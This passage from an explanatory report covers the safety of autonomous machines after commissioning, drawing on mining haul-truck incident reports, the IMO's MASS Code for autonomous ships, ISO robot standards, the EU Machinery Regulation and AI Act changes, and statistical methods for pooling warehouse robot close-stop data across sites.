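The best public evidence from mines comes from accident investigations. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision in an open pit. A controller sent an autonomous truck round a turning loop that began at an intersection that existed in the control system but was not marked on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not expect the truck to turn across its path. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

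A display in the cart could show the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of it. WorkSafe WA also blames inadequate change management for planning and assigning roads. The assumption that the control system's map matched the ground was wrong, and the report does not identify a fault in the truck's software. A mine could monitor for this mismatch by counting roads that are open in the control system but lack a signed ground inspection. If it finds even one, it should block that road to trucks.

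A road sign would have helped more than better detection. A truck travelling at 40 km/h and slowing at 2 m/s² needs 31 m to stop, plus 11 m for each second of delay before it brakes, and the other vehicle keeps approaching during that time.

A stopped truck can also be dangerous. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* describes two trucks that halted, as intended, when a communications trailer failed. The trucks then drove forward as two operators tried to board them for manual recovery. Stopping had put the trucks in a minimal risk condition for traffic, but it did not protect people boarding them. WorkSafe WA's *MSH SIR 286* (2025) recommends that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make these states recognisable in the field. It also suggests considering remote control to move trucks, which would avoid the need to board them.

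Weather can take a truck outside its ODD even when the map hasn't changed. In March 2019, after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, two autonomous trucks lost traction and collided at 14 and 27 km/h, according to *BHP blames heavy rains autonomous trucks crash*. Nobody was hurt. Some controllers of such trucks work in Perth, far from the mines. In AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, the regulator calls it "critical that local conditions are verified". Wheel slip on the first truck to cross a wet section would be a useful warning for the others.

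An investigation can be thorough even when duties are divided among several organisations. After a semi-autonomous dozer hit an excavator at the Wilpinjong mine in New South Wales and trapped its driver, the state regulator found no material breach of safety law in its first assessment. It then chose a "causal investigation", which aims to understand the accident, according to NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator*. Mine operators, equipment manufacturers and worker representatives took part, as Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* reports. Together, they probably hold most of the records such an inquiry needs.

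### Autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships. The code covers cargo ships, took effect on 1 July and is not mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Its text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

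Under the Code, the ship has one certificate and the remote operations centre has another for each ship it operates. If a centre loses its certificate, the flag state's authority should review the ship's certificate. Surveyors inspect the ship and the centre every year, and should inspect them again after major changes, which may include software updates that could affect stability or security.

If a change in the assumptions behind the approval alters how the ship operates, the responsible parties should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The Code's example is a remote centre that was approved for one ship and then takes on a second. The first ship's equipment is the same, but each operator now has less attention to give that ship.

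The Code also separates the limits of each system from those of the whole ship. Suppose fog takes the cameras outside their ODD, but the ship can still navigate safely by radar. The Code calls this a degraded state, and the ship may continue. If the ship as a whole can no longer stay within its limits, it should enter a fallback state chosen in advance. Cutting the engines is rarely enough, since a ship without power drifts. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

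The recording requirements are weaker. The logs must be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including automated decisions, but the minimum storage period is only 30 days. That is shorter than a voyage of 12,000 nautical miles at 14 knots, which takes about 36 days. The annual survey includes operational records, but by then eleven months of detailed logs may no longer exist. Owners who want to follow trends will have to keep the logs longer.

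The target is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and the Code leaves the evaluation criteria to the applicant and the flag state. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO plans a phase for gathering experience, then a mandatory code by July 2030 that would enter into force in January 2032. Until then, flag states could apply quite different criteria.

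### What the robot standards leave to the employer

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, typically arms in a factory. Its first part treats the robot as what ISO's *Robotics* (2025) calls "an incomplete machine", because the danger depends on the tool the arm holds and the space around it. The second part deals with the integrator's work, and its scope runs from design and commissioning to operation, maintenance and disposal, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-2:2025 Industrial Robot Applications*. One of its main contributions after commissioning is information for the user. *Warning! Explicit Content*, a robot vendor's article in Machine Design, explains that the user should receive a handbook on the whole robot cell, its intended use and its limits.

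The warehouse robots fall under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. It includes requirements for preparing the areas where the trucks run, because a truck that is safe in a wide aisle may crush someone in a narrow one. ISO 17757 covers autonomous mining and earth-moving machines, along with their supporting systems and infrastructure, and gives guidance on safe use throughout their life.

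| Standard | What continues after commissioning | What the employer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Use and maintenance within the limits in the handbook | Train staff, and notice when the task or the tool has changed |
| ISO 3691-4 | Operating areas that still match their prepared condition | Keep aisles clear and floors sound, and reassess a new layout |
| ISO 17757 | Safe use of the machine, its network and the site as one system | Set traffic rules, and check that roads match the control system |

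None of the three specifies how many close stops require an employer to act. Employers also have a general legal duty to assess risks at work, which in the European Union comes from a 1989 directive. An employer can meet the standard at commissioning and still have no procedure for noticing if the risk later doubles.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The recent changes to the AI Act have not moved that date (Intertek, *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*).

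An outside body must assess safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A detector that keeps learning from warehouse data clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a network that stays fixed between releases does, so a manufacturer should ask the assessor early. Annex III of the Regulation also requires machines to be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year.

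A "substantial modification" can make the site operator the legal manufacturer, who must repeat the conformity assessment. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives the main conditions. The change must be one that the manufacturer did not plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that alter the existing safety circuit or extra measures for stability or strength.

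| Change in the warehouse | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer releases a retrained network that its original assessment allowed for | Probably not |
| The operator raises top speed to 2 m/s and wires a second scanner into the brakes | Probably yes |
| A new dock door lets low sun into the scanners | No, because the building changed and not the machine |

In the second row, the robot needs another scanner because stopping with the usual margin would take 2.24 m instead of 1.47 m. The third row shows a limit of this test, because the risk may rise just as much but only the employer's general duty applies. The safety case therefore has to cover changes to the building.

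The AI Act originally covered AI safety components in machinery directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to the group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect the Act's articles on monitoring and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

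Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the move because AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards and can kill when it fails. The change does not delay protection much, since the AI Act's own duties for such products would also have started in August 2028. The main uncertainty is what the Commission will write. The law requires a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act, but a reporting duty with loose thresholds could meet that requirement and still leave most close stops unreported.

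### When to pool data across sites

A manufacturer may want to combine records from small fleets because each fleet accumulates hours slowly. If it has robots in ten warehouses like the one in the example, they accumulate 7.3 million robot-hours a year in total. Five months without an injury could then support the claim of fewer than one injury per million robot-hours, compared with four years for a single warehouse.

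Pooling data across sites is justified when the event has the same cause at each one. Control computers of the same model, running at similar temperatures, fail for much the same reasons in any building. Ten sites could together confirm the corrected AGV limit in about four years, while one site would need 41. Braking rates can be pooled across sites with the same floor and tyres. Close stops are harder to pool because they also depend on the aisles and the people in them.

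Suppose the ten sites record 3, 5, 6, 4, 7, 5, 4, 6, 5 and 21 close stops in a month. The total is 66 in 600,000 robot-hours, or 1.1 per 10,000, which is only slightly above the baseline. But the last site is far above the limit of 12 a month, perhaps because its racks end at a blind corner beside the canteen. Anyone who checked only the pooled rate would miss the problem at that site.

A simple test can show this before anyone combines the data. For each site, the analyst squares the difference between its count and the average of 6.6, then divides by 6.6. The results add up to 36.7. If all ten sites shared one rate, the sum would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time, so the analyst should not treat them as one population. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that the sites share a rate, because with few events even large differences between sites can look like chance.

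An analyst can give the other sites' records a limited weight, as a compromise between pooling them fully and ignoring them. Suppose an eleventh site opens with ten robots and records 3 close stops in its first 6,000 robot-hours. Its own record gives a rate of 5 per 10,000 robot-hours, but from only three events. Adding the full record of the nine ordinary sites lowers the estimate to 0.9, which hides the warning. If the analyst counts those nine sites as only 60,000 robot-hours, the estimate is 1.2. The right weight depends on how much ordinary sites differ from one another. Whichever estimate the analyst uses, three or more close stops in 6,000 robot-hours would occur only 1.4% of the time at the ordinary sites' rate, so someone should inspect the aisles.

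The same caution applies to claims about injuries. Ten sites without an injury support a claim about the average site, but one of them can still have a dangerous layout that goes unnoticed for years.

### How little field data is public

Outsiders can rarely do these calculations, because hardly anyone publishes industrial robot-hours. American workplace records give some idea of the harm. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths, most of them involving stationary robots. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers file with the federal workplace safety agency. Mobile robots accounted for 23 of these accidents, and the main injuries in those 23 were leg and foot fractures.

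Mobile robots are involved in about three reported accidents a year, but without the number of robots or their hours of use, we can't tell whether they are very safe or just rare. The reports cover only serious outcomes, such as a hospital admission or an amputation, and leave out many states that run their own safety programmes. They also seldom include the software version or sensor data that an engineer would need to find the cause.

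Mining has no better incident data. Pascoe (2020) describes the thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* as the first to evaluate such incidents at a mine, although autonomous trucks had by then been hauling ore in Western Australia for more than a decade. Regulators could improve the data with little effort by asking employers to add the machine's model and the site fleet's operating hours for that year to the injury forms they already file.
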